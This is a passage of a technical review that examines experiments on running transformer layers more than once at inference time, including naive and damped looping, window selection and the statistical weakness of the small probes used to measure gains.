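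*CircuitProbe* (Panuganti, 2026) states that moving a window by even one layer removes the benefit or makes the model worse, but its experiments couldn't have shown this because the windows' starting points were five layers apart. The experiments covered ten configurations of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model and twelve of Mistral 7B, with windows of three or five layers. In Qwen, layers 3 to 5 came out best, and the window starting five layers later, at layer 8, did worse.

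The paper also counts a prediction as successful if it falls within two layers of the best window. A prediction two layers off would be useless if shifting the window by even one layer ruined the result. Ng's frontier also suggests that a one-layer change at each end is tolerable, since layers 31 to 33 and layers 30 to 34 had nearly equal gains.

Panuganti's CircuitProbe is meant to find good windows without testing each one. It runs 10 to 50 short texts through a model and measures how much each layer changes the residual stream. It then gives windows two scores. One is high where the size of the changes settles down after the first few layers, and the other is high where the changes are unusually large. In nine models, the first score was highest for a window starting at about 10 to 25 percent of the depth, and the second for a window at the very end. Neither was highest in the middle,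 where Ng found the best windows.

That pattern may reflect the scores more than the effect of repetition. The stream changes erratically in the first layers of most transformers and a great deal in the last ones, so scores of this kind will nearly always point to those two places. Running the windows twice is the real test, and Panuganti had results for three models. In Microsoft's Phi-4, repeating either the early window (layers 6 to 10) or the late one (33 to 38) raised the score on a reasoning probe by 5.9 points, but the early window raised the arithmetic score by 7.6 points while the late one lowered it by 4.0. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the paper's text gives layers 3 to 5 as the top prediction, but its table of predictions gives layers 6 to 10.

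The reasoning probe evidently had only 17 questions, since every score Panuganti reports for it is a multiple of 1/17. Each question therefore accounts for 5.9 points. The largest gain came from repeating layers 2 to 4 of Mistral 7B, which raised the number of correct answers from 5 to 12. On a broader benchmark of 250 questions, repeating layers in the same model lowered accuracy from 52.8 to 47.2 percent.

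Panuganti ran this benchmark on six models and concluded that repetition helps models with up to 3 billion parameters and harms larger ones. The three smallest Qwen 2.5 models gained 2.4, 0.4 and 4.8 points, and TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, gained 10.0. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model lost 1.6. With 250 questions, the standard error is about 3 points, so only TinyLlama's gain is much larger than the noise. Oddly, the unmodified Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 60 percent, while the ones with 3 and 7 billion scored about 50. The program marked a response correct if the expected answer appeared anywhere in it, so the results may partly reflect how the models wrote their answers.

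### Single layers and early layers

A hobbyist's replication on a smaller model found that repeating one layer was often enough to raise the score. *One Layer, +12%*, from Austin's Nerdy Things, repeated Ng's full search on the 36-layer Qwen3-4B, testing 667 configurations on the same 16 arithmetic problems and 16 scenes. Running layer 21 a second time raised the combined score by 11.9 percent, from 1.054 to 1.179. The best window, layers 14 to 35, gained 14.0 percent but needed 61 percent more compute than the unmodified model.

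The heatmap resembled Ng's, with damage in the corners and improvement along the middle, and its author describes the early boundary as a cliff. The best results don't fit this description very well. The best-scoring window extends to the last layer, which is supposed to be unrepeatable, and running layer 2 twice raised the score by 3.4 percent even though layer 2 comes before that boundary.

Of the 35 single layers in the sweep, 14 beat the unmodified model. About half would do so if a second pass changed the scores purely at random, so 14 is not surprisingly high, although the post presents it that way. The gain from layer 21 equals two arithmetic problems out of 16. It might well be real, since several nearby layers also did well, but this probe can't establish that.

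The most direct challenge to the stages picture comes from Eyal, Dershowitz and Bar (2025), in *Layer Duplication in LLMs*. They took four Pythia models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters, repeated a single layer in each test, and scored the results on ten multiple-choice tasks from BigBench. The paper calls the repeated units self-attention layers, but the added computation it reports, about 1/N of the original for a model with N layers, fits a whole layer including the MLP.

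Running a layer one extra time helped most in the first tenth of the model, where it raised scores by an average of 8.8 percent over the unmodified model. Repeating middle layers gave mixed results, and repeating late layers usually lowered scores. In a smaller check, repeating the very first layer improved Pythia 6.9B by 8.4 percent and Llama 3.1 8B by 6.8 percent. When Eyal and colleagues added a small trained component that set how much of the second pass to use, the component also relied most on the early layers.

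A model can depend completely on a layer and still work when that layer runs twice. The stages of inference suggest that repeating the first layer would be harmful, partly because deleting or swapping it does so much damage, but that damage doesn't show what repeating it would do.

It is less clear how much the result shows about benefit. Small Pythia models are close to guessing on many of these tasks, so small differences look large when reported as relative changes. The task about putting events in order has 39 examples, so for a model that gets a quarter of them right, one more correct answer is a relative gain of 10 percent. A model that is nearly guessing also has little accuracy to lose when a change damages it. Repeating late layers did lower the scores, though, so the tests could detect some damage.

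Eyal and colleagues give inconsistent figures for one case. They first report that running the first layer of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model once more improved performance on an odd-word-out task by 7 percent, but later report that the score rose from 0.25 to 0.34, which is 36 percent. To explain the gains, they compared attention patterns with and without the extra pass and found that the odd word received less attention from the other words. They examined only examples that the altered model got right and the original got wrong. In examples chosen that way, attention would probably shift in a helpful direction even if the extra pass did as much harm as good overall.

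These searches found the best window at different depths. The winning windows start at 56 percent of the depth in Qwen2-72B, 58 percent in Qwen3-4B, 30 percent in Devstral and 6 percent in Mistral 7B, and Eyal and colleagues recommend the first layers. The best width ranges from 1 layer to 22. Perhaps each model has its own best window, as Ng and Panuganti both believe. But the results would also vary like this if many windows had similar small effects and chance determined which scored highest.

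### Picking the best of many windows

To estimate the role of luck, suppose that no window has any real effect and that the measured gains scatter around zero with standard deviation σ. On average, the best of 10 independent windows will then show a gain of 1.5σ, the best of 100 a gain of 2.5σ, and the best of 1,000 a gain of 3.2σ.

If a second pass changes the result on two questions of a 17-question probe, and each change is as likely to help as to hurt, the standard deviation σ of the net change is √2 questions, or 8.3 percentage points. The best of ten windows with no real effect would then gain about 13 points on average. Broadway's *Llama-3.1-8B-RYS-18-22-GGUF* reports a gain of 11.8 points on a reasoning probe from running layers 18 to 21 of Llama 3.1 8B twice. The scores, 82.35 percent before and 94.11 percent after, match 14 and 16 correct answers out of 17. The same model's arithmetic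 score rose by 6.4 points and its emotion score fell by 5.6.

Neighbouring windows share most of their layers, so a search over 3,240 windows contains far fewer than 3,240 independent attempts. This lowers the gain we should expect from luck alone, but it also means that luck can produce large red patches in the heatmaps. If repeating layers 24 to 34 happens to produce the right answer to a difficult cube root, repeating layers 24 to 33 and 25 to 34 probably will too. This weakens the common argument that the patches reflect a real effect because independent errors would produce scattered dots. The patches show that similar windows have similar effects on those 16 questions.

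The best remedy is to choose a window using one set of questions and test it on another. The table lists cases where someone did this and reported both results.

| Model | Windows | Gain on the small probe | Result on other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, arithmetic (Ng) | 24–34 in the search, 26–33 after re-measurement | +12.0 points, 16 problems | +2.8 points, 120 problems |
| Qwen3.5-27B, emotions (Ng) | 29–33 in the search, 26–33 after re-measurement | +9.8 points, 16 scenes | +10.1 points, 139 scenes |
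| Mistral 7B (Panuganti) | 2–4 | +41.2 points, 17 questions | −5.6 points, 250 questions |
| Qwen3.8-27B (XpressAI) | 16–19 | +11.8 points, evidently 17 questions | +0.6 points, 1,006 questions |

The last row comes from XpressAI's *Qwen3.8-27B-RYS-GGUF*. After its small probe, XpressAI tested both models on 1,006 questions from a benchmark on calling software functions correctly. The model with repeated layers got 36 questions right that the original got wrong, and got 30 wrong that the original got right. If the extra pass made no difference overall, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance more than half the time. XpressAI acknowledges that the gain isn't statistically decisive.

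Gains also shrink for reasons other than selection. Function calling is a different skill from solving puzzles, so a window might help with one and not the other. Mistral's seven extra correct answers are too many to explain by picking the luckiest of twelve windows, which suggests that the second pass had a real effect that didn't help on the broader benchmark. In Ng's case, the new arithmetic problems had fewer cube roots and may have been easier. On the old problems, the unmodified model already scored 0.876 in Ng's single-layer runs. Adding the best window's gain gives 0.997, close to the maximum, so the probe couldn't have distinguished a good window from an excellent one.

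The emotion score is the exception, since its gain was as large on 139 scenes as on 16. Even so, Ng used the same 259 questions to choose the four frontier windows from 397 candidates and to measure their published gains. This matters a great deal for arithmetic, where the frontier windows gained between 1.8 and 2.8 points. If a second pass changes the result on a tenth of the 120 problems, chance alone gives a standard deviation of 2.9 points. The emotion gains are probably too large for selection to explain, but confirming them would take a third set of scenes not used to choose the windows.

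## How performance falls as the number of passes grows

Nearly all the gains in the previous section came from one extra pass. Researchers have run far fewer experiments with a third, fourth or sixth pass, and they count passes differently. "Repeated three times" can mean three runs in total or three more after the first. All counts below are K, the total number of runs, and all loops are naive unless stated otherwise.

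### Repeating the centre of Llama 2

In their most damaging experiment, Sun and colleagues replaced the layers around layer 16 of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with copies of layer 16. With five layers affected, for example, layer 16 ran five times in a row. Scores fell quickly towards random guessing as the number of affected layers grew.

In this test, the model loses the layers neighbouring layer 16 and also runs layer 16 several times. Skipping removes the same neighbours but never runs layer 16, and it did less harm. The missing neighbours therefore can't explain the difference in harm on their own, but they may have made the extra passes more harmful. Patrawala and colleagues found that adjacent layers often counteract each other's updates, and here the layers that might have corrected layer 16 were gone.

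Two other experiments keep every layer and so avoid the problem. When Sun and colleagues ran groups of middle layers in parallel, looping the group three times improved the scores except when the group contained only the centre layer. That case amounts to running the centre layer with K = 3 in an otherwise intact model. In an appendix, they also ran layers of Llama 2 two and three times to test whether extra internal passes could replace some of the computation a model normally does by generating more tokens. The scores stayed below those of the unmodified model. They present this result as a graph, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

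They argue that performance falls because repeating a middle layer pushes the residual stream out of the representation space that the middle layers share. They compared a version of Llama 2 that skipped five layers with one that replaced them with copies of the centre layer. With skipping, the cosine similarities between the streams at different depths followed the same pattern as in the full model. With copies, the streams became less similar, and their variance rose sharply in the last two layers. In the painter analogy, one painter keeps adding wheels to the canvas until it no longer resembles anything the later painters have worked on.

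Sun and colleagues found this drift in a version of that model with missing layers. Measuring it in an intact model with extra passes would test the explanation more cleanly.

### Four and six passes through four layers

Chen and colleagues give the clearest figures for larger K. When they ran layers 12 to 15 of the 28-layer Qwen3-1.7B model six times, its average accuracy over 16 tests fell from 55.60 to 37.89 percent. They report that accuracy kept falling as they added passes.

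The score of 37.89 percent after six passes through the middle window is worse than it looks, because guessing earns a fair number of points on multiple-choice tests. Another experiment gives a rough floor. Running all 28 layers twice wrecked the model even with damping, and it averaged 27.81 percent on the same tests. The six passes cost the model nearly two-thirds of its original score above that floor.

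A smaller Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, lost 10.21 points on its benchmark average when four of its middle layers ran four times. Its perplexity on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, rose from about 13 to 1,054, which means the typical probability it gave the right word fell from about 1 in 13 to 1 in 1,000. The benchmark average doesn't reflect much of this damage, because a multiple-choice answer stays correct as long as the right option scores higher than the few others. The appendix calls this a six-task experiment but reports the change in the 16-task average, so the 10.21 figure is somewhat uncertain, but the rise in perplexity is large enough to show the damage regardless.

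Another problem is that one of the paper's tables lists a gain of 0.51 points for naive looping at K = 2, which conflicts with a decline that begins at the first extra pass. The figure is probably an error, because Chen and colleagues report exactly the same gain elsewhere for damped looping of the same window at K = 2.

A related experiment suggests a loss instead. It used full-size updates, as naive looping does, but rescaled the stream to a fixed length at each pass. The average score was 52.30 percent at K = 2 and 43.10 percent at K = 3, which is 3.3 and 12.5 points below the unmodified model. Rescaling may itself lower scores, so the naive K = 2 result for this model is best treated as unknown.

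Chen and colleagues also ran naive loops with K = 4 on Llama 3.2 3B and on Moonlight, a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters. Accuracy fell by several points on all three multiple-choice tests they gave each model. They call this a collapse, which may be fair even for a modest drop if the original score was close to chance. On the science test GPQA, for instance, the unmodified Llama model scored 29.91 percent, while guessing among four options would average 25 percent.

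### Three passes through every window

A bad choice of window could explain any one of these losses. Lys and colleagues partly ruled this out by trying every start and end layer in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, with a loop count of 3. Every version scored below the unmodified model's 68.75 percent on WinoGrande, and some came close to 50 percent, which is chance on a test with two options. Even layers 10 to 13, the best window once they had added damping, did worse than no loop.

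None of the 351 possible windows in Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers scored above the baseline. If the extra passes made no difference, about half of the windows should have done so by chance. The windows overlap, which weakens this argument, but the lack of any improvement is still strong evidence that the extra passes do harm. Gemma 2's additional normalisation might have made it better suited to repetition, but it was evidently not enough to produce a gain.

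However, this result comes from one model and one test, and the full heatmap is in the code repository instead of the paper. Some of the windows may have lost very little performance.

The loop count of 3 probably means K = 3, since one of the paper's formulas has three runs in total. Another formula applies the window three times to a state taken from a standard pass, which could mean K = 4.

### One layer run up to eight times

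*LLM Neuroanatomy II* covers the widest range of pass counts. Ng ran each of the 64 layers of Qwen3.5-27B two to eight times, repeating only one layer in each version, and scored the resulting 448 versions on the original 16 arithmetic problems and 16 emotional scenes.

The best version ran layer 10 three times, which raised its arithmetic score by 0.077 and its emotion score by 0.007. The best version for emotion ran layer 27 twice, gaining 0.013 on that test but losing 0.041 in arithmetic. Neither version used more than three passes, although 320 of the 448 versions did. If the number of passes made no difference, both would have three or fewer about 8 percent of the time, so this is only weak evidence against using more passes.

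Layer 10 provides the only reported gain from a third pass in an ordinary model, and this gain of 1.2 problems out of 16 could easily be luck. If 448 independent versions had no real effect, the best would still gain about three standard deviations on average, so a standard deviation of less than half a problem would be enough to produce the result. Layer 10 is only 16 percent of the way through the model, well before the single windows that did best in Ng's search, although the best combination of windows included it.

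Ng later remeasured 97 of the single-layer versions on larger tests, presumably including layer 10 run three times. That version wasn't on the efficiency frontier, but layer 33 run twice was, so layer 33 must have done at least as well overall with half the extra computation.

When searching over combinations, Ng allowed the same window to repeat more than once. The best combinations used different windows, though two windows in the top-scoring combination overlapped at layers 43 and 44.

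### Large losses from a single extra pass

Accuracy can fall sharply even when K is low. Sukthanker and Cameron ran layers 13 to 19 of the 36-layer Qwen3-8B model twice without damping, and accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, fell from 76.3 to 54.0 percent. This drop is larger than the one for Qwen3-1.7B with six passes through four layers, even though the loop added only 7 layer runs instead of 20. The damped version of this loop also ran the MLP in layer 16 extra times. If the undamped version did too, those runs may explain part of the loss.

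The type of test probably accounts for some of the difference, since one mistake can ruin a written solution. If solutions are 500 tokens long, one fatal mistake about every 1,400 tokens would be enough to cause the whole drop.

The same model, Qwen3-8B, also gained from a second pass in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*. Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026) ran each window of layers twice and, in separate tests, deleted it, measuring accuracy on MMLU-Pro questions from six subjects. Either change ruined accuracy when the window included layers from both sides of layer 6. Beyond layer 25, deletion did little harm. Between layers 6 and 25, deletion lowered accuracy, but running a well-chosen window twice raised it, most of all for layers 18 to 22.

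Deleting and repeating the same windows of layers provides a fair comparison that wasn't possible with Lad and colleagues' data. In this model, the two tests gave similar results for the early layers but not for the middle, where the most useful window to repeat was in a region where deleting layers hurt performance. The gain from repeating layers 18 to 22 is less certain than the early boundary, because that window was the best of 666 on the questions used to choose it.

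Westerhoff and colleagues also searched for the shortest sequence of layers that correctly answered each question in a large set of mathematics problems. The search could run groups of up to four layers as many as five times. Across six models, the shortest sequence ran no group more than twice for 74 to 86 percent of the solved questions. Searching for short sequences favours low values of K, so this result suggests that K above 2 is often unnecessary, but not that it is harmful.

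### Models that grew by copying layers

A model's training can affect how many passes it can run before performance falls, even if that training never included a loop. *From Growing to Looping* (Kapl, Angelis and colleagues, 2026) studied depth-grown models, which start with few layers and gain more during training by copying layers in the middle. The copies then learn separately, so the finished model has the same design as an ordinary one. The researchers repeated four-layer windows in two grown models and an ordinary model, all with 1.7 billion parameters and 24 layers.

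On a task that involved copying words, repetition as much as doubled the grown models' accuracy. The second pass brought the largest improvement, and accuracy usually peaked at K = 3 and often fell with further passes. The ordinary model rarely benefited, and its accuracy fell noticeably at K = 4 on a task about keeping track of variables (if a = 3 and c = a, what is c?).

The copying probably explains the difference. In a grown model, the layer after a four-layer window may have begun as a copy of the window's first layer. Sending the window's output back to that first layer would then resemble a connection the model had throughout its later training. This fits the argument that repetition needs layers that share an operation as well as a representation. Yet even these models usually did best with three passes on the very simple tasks that Kapl and colleagues tested.

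### Limits and missing measurements

The table lists the naive results in order of K. Changes are in percentage points where the source gives a figure.

| Source | Model | Window | K | Task | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sukthanker and Cameron | Qwen3-8B | 13–19 | 2 | MATH-500 | −22.3 |
| Westerhoff and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 18–22, best of all windows | 2 | MMLU-Pro, six subjects | Gain |
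| *LLM Neuroanatomy II* | Qwen3.5-27B | 27 | 2 | 16 scenes; 16 arithmetic problems | +1.3; −4.1 |
| Sun and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | Layers of the intact model | 2 and 3 | Several benchmarks | Loss |
| Lys and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | Every window | 3, possibly 4 | WinoGrande | Loss in every case |
| *LLM Neuroanatomy II* | Qwen3.5-27B | 10 | 3 | 16 scenes; 16 arithmetic problems | +0.7; +7.7 |
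| Kapl and colleagues | Depth-grown, 1.7B | Four middle layers | 3 | Copying words | Up to double the accuracy |
| Kapl and colleagues | Ordinary, 1.7B | Four middle layers | 4 | Tracking variables | Noticeable loss |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen3-0.6B | Four middle layers | 4 | Average of 16 tests | −10.2 |
| Chen and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B and Moonlight | Middle layers | 4 | Three multiple-choice tests each | Loss of several points |
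| Chen and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B | 12–15 | 6 | Average of 16 tests | −17.7 |

In ordinary frozen models, a second pass can help or seriously harm performance, depending on the window and the task. At K = 3, the only reported gain is the doubtful one from layer 10. At K = 4 and above, models from several families show clear losses, and there are no clear gains. There is therefore little reason to use naive looping beyond K = 2, and even K = 2 needs testing on the intended task, though damping raises these limits.

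It is much less clear how the limit changes with model size. Among models that use all their weights for every token, the largest with a reported result for a multi-layer window at K = 3 or more is the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Ng's result on a 72-billion-parameter model used K = 2. Larger models might tolerate more passes, perhaps because each of their layers makes a smaller change to the stream, but these experiments can't show whether they do. The two Qwen3 results from Chen and colleagues differ in both model size and K, so comparing them reveals little about the effect of either.

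Lys and colleagues tried every window at a single K, Ng tried many values of K on single layers, and Chen and colleagues followed one four-layer window. None of them varied width, position and K together. There are no naive figures for wide windows at K = 4 or more, and the whole-model test by Chen and colleagues used damping. Most of the figures at K = 3 and above come from multiple-choice tests or very short answers, so written reasoning is largely untested at those pass counts. Given the MATH-500 result at K = 2, losses on long solutions could be considerably larger.

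Westerhoff and colleagues compared deletion with repetition only at K = 2, so their results don't show whether windows that are safe to delete stay safe to repeat over four or eight passes.

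## Why extra passes overshoot, and what damping recovers

Chen and colleagues explain the failure of naive looping with an idea from numerical analysis. On their account, each pass moves the residual stream one step along a path, and training fitted the later layers to the stream as it is after exactly one step. Extra full-size steps carry the stream too far, but smaller steps would allow extra passes while leaving the stream in roughly the usual place.

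### One pass as one step along a path

Suppose a quantity x changes at a rate that depends only on its current value, so that dx/dt = F(x). Euler's method follows such a path in short straight lines. It multiplies the current rate by a step size h, adds the result to x, and works out the rate again at the new point:

x(t + h) ≈ x(t) + h F(x(t)).

With h = 1, the right-hand side is x + F(x), which is the update a layer or a window applies to the residual stream. Chen and colleagues therefore treat one pass through the window as a single Euler step from time 0 to time 1. A second naive pass is another step of size 1, so K passes approximate the state at time K, but in training the later layers received only the state at time 1.

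To make K passes and still arrive at time 1, each step must have size 1/K. This gives the damped update

x_{k+1} = x_k + (1/K) F(x_k) = (1 − 1/K) x_k + (1/K) g(x_k).

For K = 2, the result is x + ½F(x) + ½F(x + ½F(x)). A naive loop adds its updates, while the damped loop averages them, so its total update can't grow unless the individual updates do. Damping also reduces the backward jump in whole-window repetition, because on the second pass the window's first layer receives a stream halfway between its usual input and the window's output.

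A further version anchors the result to the original output:

output = β g(x) + (1 − β) x_K,

where x_K is the stream after K damped steps. Setting β = 1 gives the unmodified model, and β = 0 gives plain damping. With K = 2 and β = 0.5, the first update has a weight of 0.75 and the second a weight of 0.25. The anchor needs no additional pass, because the first damped step already requires g(x).

### Whether time 1 is the right target

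The match with Euler's method is exact, but only because any function g(x) can be written as x + (g(x) − x), so it isn't specific to transformers. The path also depends on the choice of window. Treating four layers as one window gives a single step along one path, while treating each layer as its own window gives four steps along four different paths, with a different end point.

Smaller steps approach the true x(1), but the claim that x(1) suits the later layers better than g(x) needs evidence. Chen and colleagues write that finer steps strictly improve on the single step. This is true for solving the differential equation, but the model was trained to lower the loss of predictions made from g(x). A single ordinary pass produces the stream that the later layers normally receive, so measured against that stream it has no error.

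Damping limits the harm when repetition is a mistake, but it gives up most of the benefit when repetition works, as two earlier examples show. Converting 212 degrees Fahrenheit to Celsius twice gave 37.8 instead of 100. Two damped passes give 112.4, which is much closer but still worse than converting once. For the square root of 2 (about 1.414), one pass from a guess of 1 gives 1.5 and two undamped passes give 1.417. Two damped passes give 1.338, which is nearly as far off as a single pass.

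Chen and colleagues illustrate their account with a toy network that has three residual layers and a two-dimensional stream. The table gives its mean squared error on test data.

| Loop | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.015 | 2.88 | 335 |
| Damped | 0.015 | 0.36 | 1.04 |

Damping cut the error to an eighth of its undamped value at K = 2 and to less than a three-hundredth at K = 8. But even the damped error was 24 times the unmodified network's at K = 2 and 69 times at K = 8. If finer steps gave the final layers a better input, the error should have fallen as K rose. The toy network's results support the idea that extra passes overshoot and count against the idea that smaller steps refine the result.

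### Gains on language models

Real models did better than the toy model. Chen and colleagues tested damped loops on seven model families, mostly using multiple-choice knowledge tests. The table lists some of the largest gains, with standard errors calculated from the usual size of each test.

| Model | Test | Unmodified | Damped loop | Change in points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
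| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | MMLU-Pro | 57.14 | 59.79 | +2.64 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | GPQA | 33.71 | 35.71 | +2.01 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | MMLU | 68.15 | 69.45 | +1.30 | 0.4 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | ARC-Challenge | 48.29 | 50.59 | +2.30 | 1.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPQA | 27.90 | 29.69 | +1.79 | 2.1 |
| Moonlight | OpenBookQA (school science) | 31.60 | 32.80 | +1.20 | 2.1 |

The gains on MMLU-Pro and MMLU are several times their standard errors. The two GPQA gains amount to nine and eight questions out of 448.

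Chen and colleagues give no confidence intervals. They report that repeated runs differ by at most 0.5 points on small tests, but rerunning the same questions doesn't show how much the score would change with different ones. Across 45 combinations of model and test, they count 12 changes too small to matter and 27 gains of more than 0.3 points, which on GPQA is between one and two questions.

They also report that the gains concentrate on hard scientific and quantitative subjects. When they ran layers 17 to 19 of Qwen3-4B-Base twice, seven of MMLU's 57 subjects improved by 2 points or more, but the average over all 57 fell by 0.11 points. College physics improved the most, by 5.88 points. That subject has only about 100 questions, so the gain is six more correct answers, and the best few of 57 small tests would show gains like this by luck.

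### Tuning for each test

Chen and colleagues state repeatedly that they used one recipe, without tuning it for individual combinations of model and test, but their appendices contradict this. One lists the "best loop configuration found" for each combination. Qwen3-4B-Instruct uses layers 15 to 18 on most tests but layers 11 to 14 on two others, and Llama 3.2 3B uses three different windows on four tests. The pass count, the treatment of the cache and the order of repetition vary too. Another appendix describes a search over 16 configurations for each combination, or about 720 pairings in total.

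As a safeguard, Chen and colleagues scored candidates on 16 tasks and then kept only those that also did no harm on MMLU, which has about 14,000 questions. This ruled out some candidates that had done well on the 16 tasks. Repeating layers 7 to 10 of Qwen3-1.7B, for example, gained 0.92 points on those tasks but lost 1.38 on MMLU. But a screen like this should select one configuration for each model, and the same model has different windows for different tests, so the score on each test probably influenced the choice of window for that test.

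To estimate how much luck could contribute, suppose a loop changes the result on 5 percent of GPQA's questions, and each change is as likely to help as to hurt. The standard deviation of the net change is then 1.1 points, and the best of 16 such loops would gain about 1.9 points on average, which is close to both reported gains on GPQA. MMLU-Pro has 12,000 questions, so the same assumptions give a gain of only 0.4 points there, and luck can't account for the 2.64-point gain.

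In the fairest test, Chen and colleagues fixed the window and pass count in advance. They ran layers 22 to 24 of Qwen3-30B, a mixture-of-experts model, twice with damping. The looped model scored slightly better than the unmodified one on all nine measures listed in the main text. But damped looping improved only eight of the full set of 19 tasks, no more than we would expect if it had no overall effect. The largest gain was 1.14 points on CommonsenseQA, about one standard error. Accuracy on the 198-question GPQA-Diamond fell by 1.51 points.

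Sukthanker and Cameron independently tested the same anchored update, repeating seven middle layers of Qwen3-8B with K = 2 and β = 0.25. Accuracy rose from 89.4 to 91.4 percent on GSM8K (p = 0.06) and from 76.0 to 76.6 percent on MATH-500 (p = 0.74). With other loops chosen by their search, they found significant gains on GSM8K and MMLU-Pro for the same model, but mostly insignificant changes for models with 1.7 and 14 billion parameters. A 32-billion-parameter model scored higher on all six tests, by 0.4 to 1.7 points.

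A much freer search produced gains of a similar size. In *Evolving Loop Programs* (2026), a language model rewrote the loop's code, including the update rule, and used test scores to guide its changes. The selected program raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 63.81 to 65.48 percent on 4,145 questions.

Damped looping seems to improve some models' scores by one to three points on some tests. The evidence doesn't show that any single recipe works on most models without tuning.

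### How wide the window can be, and where it works

Chen and colleagues varied the width of the window in the 28-layer Qwen3-1.7B-Base model, always centred near the middle and with two damped passes.

| Layers in the window | Change in the 16-task average, in points |
|---|---|
| 1 | +0.18 |
| 2 | +0.06 |
| 3 | +0.21 |
| 4 | +0.55 |
| 6 | −0.82 |
| 12 | −0.63 |
| 28 (all) | −27.73 |

Four layers also beat three in Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.2 3B, while three did better in the smallest Qwen3 model. The differences between one and four layers are too small to establish a best width. The limit of about six layers doesn't hold for every model, since Sukthanker and Cameron's seven-layer windows worked in a larger one.

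The collapse when all 28 layers are repeated makes sense, even with damping. After the first half-step, the first layer receives the average of the token embeddings and the model's final state. In a narrow window, the input and output are much more alike, so their average is closer to what that window's first layer received in training.

In seven of the nine models that Chen and colleagues compared, the best window was centred between 0.45 and 0.60 of the depth. This result is less precise than it sounds, because their search concentrated on centres between 0.40 and 0.70, and the band covers half of that range. If the best window were equally likely to fall anywhere in that range, at least seven of the nine would land in the band about 9 percent of the time.

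The range of layers where repetition helps can also be very broad. In Qwen3-4B-Base, 13 of the 16 four-layer windows tested improved the 16-task average when repeated, at relative depths from 0.19 to 0.83. In Qwen3-1.7B-Base, 9 of 17 did, about what chance would produce.

Sukthanker and Cameron provide better evidence for repeating the middle layers. They chose windows by confidence-corrected perplexity instead of benchmark scores. Across 26 searches, the best loops were centred at 0.47 ± 0.03 of the model's depth. They also moved a damped seven-layer window through Qwen3-8B. Windows that started in the first seven layers destroyed the model's performance, those that started at layers 8 to 16 improved it, and later ones made no difference or did harm. Westerhoff and colleagues found an early boundary in almost the same place in this model without damping, so damping apparently can't prevent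 the damage from repeating the early layers.

The rule fails in at least one newer model family. For Qwen3.5, the same kind of search selected eight layers at the start of the model, and repeating windows that started at layers 13 to 20 made its predictions worse. This might be because those loops used full-size steps, or because three-quarters of Qwen3.5's layers use a different form of attention.

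### Expert routing

Repetition causes an additional problem in mixture-of-experts models, where a router in each layer uses the residual stream to choose which small expert MLPs process each token. In whole-window repetition, each layer receives a slightly different stream on each pass, which can be enough to switch a token to other experts. The update then jumps instead of changing gradually, so the smooth-path description no longer holds. Chen and colleagues call this routing thrash. Their remedy is layer-by-layer repetition, in which the router chooses once and the layer applies the same experts on every pass.

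They present this as a requirement for mixture-of-experts models, but their results don't support that. Of the 13 results for such models in their list of best configurations, nine came from whole-window repetition, including the gain of 2.30 points for Qwen1.5-MoE and every result reported for Qwen3-30B.

In a direct comparison on two models, layer-by-layer repetition did better than whole-window repetition on seven of nine tests. But the whole-window loops ran three times and the layer-by-layer loops apparently only twice, so the number of passes could explain the difference. Four of the layer-by-layer gains for Moonlight also match, to within rounding, the best results listed elsewhere in the paper. Those results come from three different windows, and one of the results used whole-window repetition.

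Routing thrash may still occur. To test for it, one could store each layer's choice of experts on the first pass and reuse it in both orders of repetition. If whole-window loops then performed as well as the other order, changes in routing would be the cause of the gap.

### What the cache should hold

Chen and colleagues discard the keys and values from each pass, then run the window once more to write a single set. That last run can start from either the stream that entered the window or the stream that left the loop. The table gives the change in Qwen3-4B-Instruct's accuracy, in points, for both choices and for writing no keys or values.

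| Test | Stream entering the window | Stream leaving the loop | No entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, with written reasoning | +2.64 | +1.00 | −8.86 |
| MBPP, short programs | +0.20 | +0.80 | −23.40 |

Chen and colleagues suggest the first choice for long answers and the second for short, structured ones, but this is little more than a guess because it rests on one test of each kind.

The first choice keeps the loop from affecting the window's cache. The loop doesn't change the layers before the window, so for the same text, the window receives the same stream as in the unmodified model. One ordinary pass through the window therefore stores the same keys and values as the unmodified model would. The loop then affects later tokens only through the layers after the window. The largest gain in the paper thus comes from a version that removes much of the loop's influence.

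### Averaging with earlier states

Lys and colleagues control the loop by averaging states instead of shrinking steps. They start from g(x), the window's ordinary output, and run the window on it again. Before any further pass, they mix the new state with earlier ones in one of three ways. The uniform method weights all states so far equally. The moving average mixes the newest state with g(x) in a fixed proportion. Auto-alignment gives more weight to states with a larger dot product with g(x).

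In Chen and colleagues' terms, these loops still go past time 1, but more slowly than naive loops. The table shows the size of the total update, as a multiple of a single pass's update, if every pass produced the same update. The calculation for the moving average uses equal proportions.

| Method | K = 2 | K = 3 | K = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Uniform average | 1.5 | 1.83 | 2.45 |
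| Moving average | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.97 |
| Damped steps | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The uniform total is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K, which grows without limit as K increases. This may be why the uniform method got worse from about six passes in Chen and colleagues' experiments, while their own loop remained stable up to 24.

Lys and colleagues chose a window for each model by its WinoGrande score and used the same window for the other tests. The table shows changes in percentage points for the uniform method, which they found the most reliable. They didn't report GSM8K results for Llama.

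| Test | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | +0.78 | +0.08 | +0.48 |
| ARC-Easy | −0.29 | 0.00 | −0.38 |
| ARC-Challenge | +0.59 | +0.34 | −0.09 |
| GSM8K | +0.98 | +0.06 | – |
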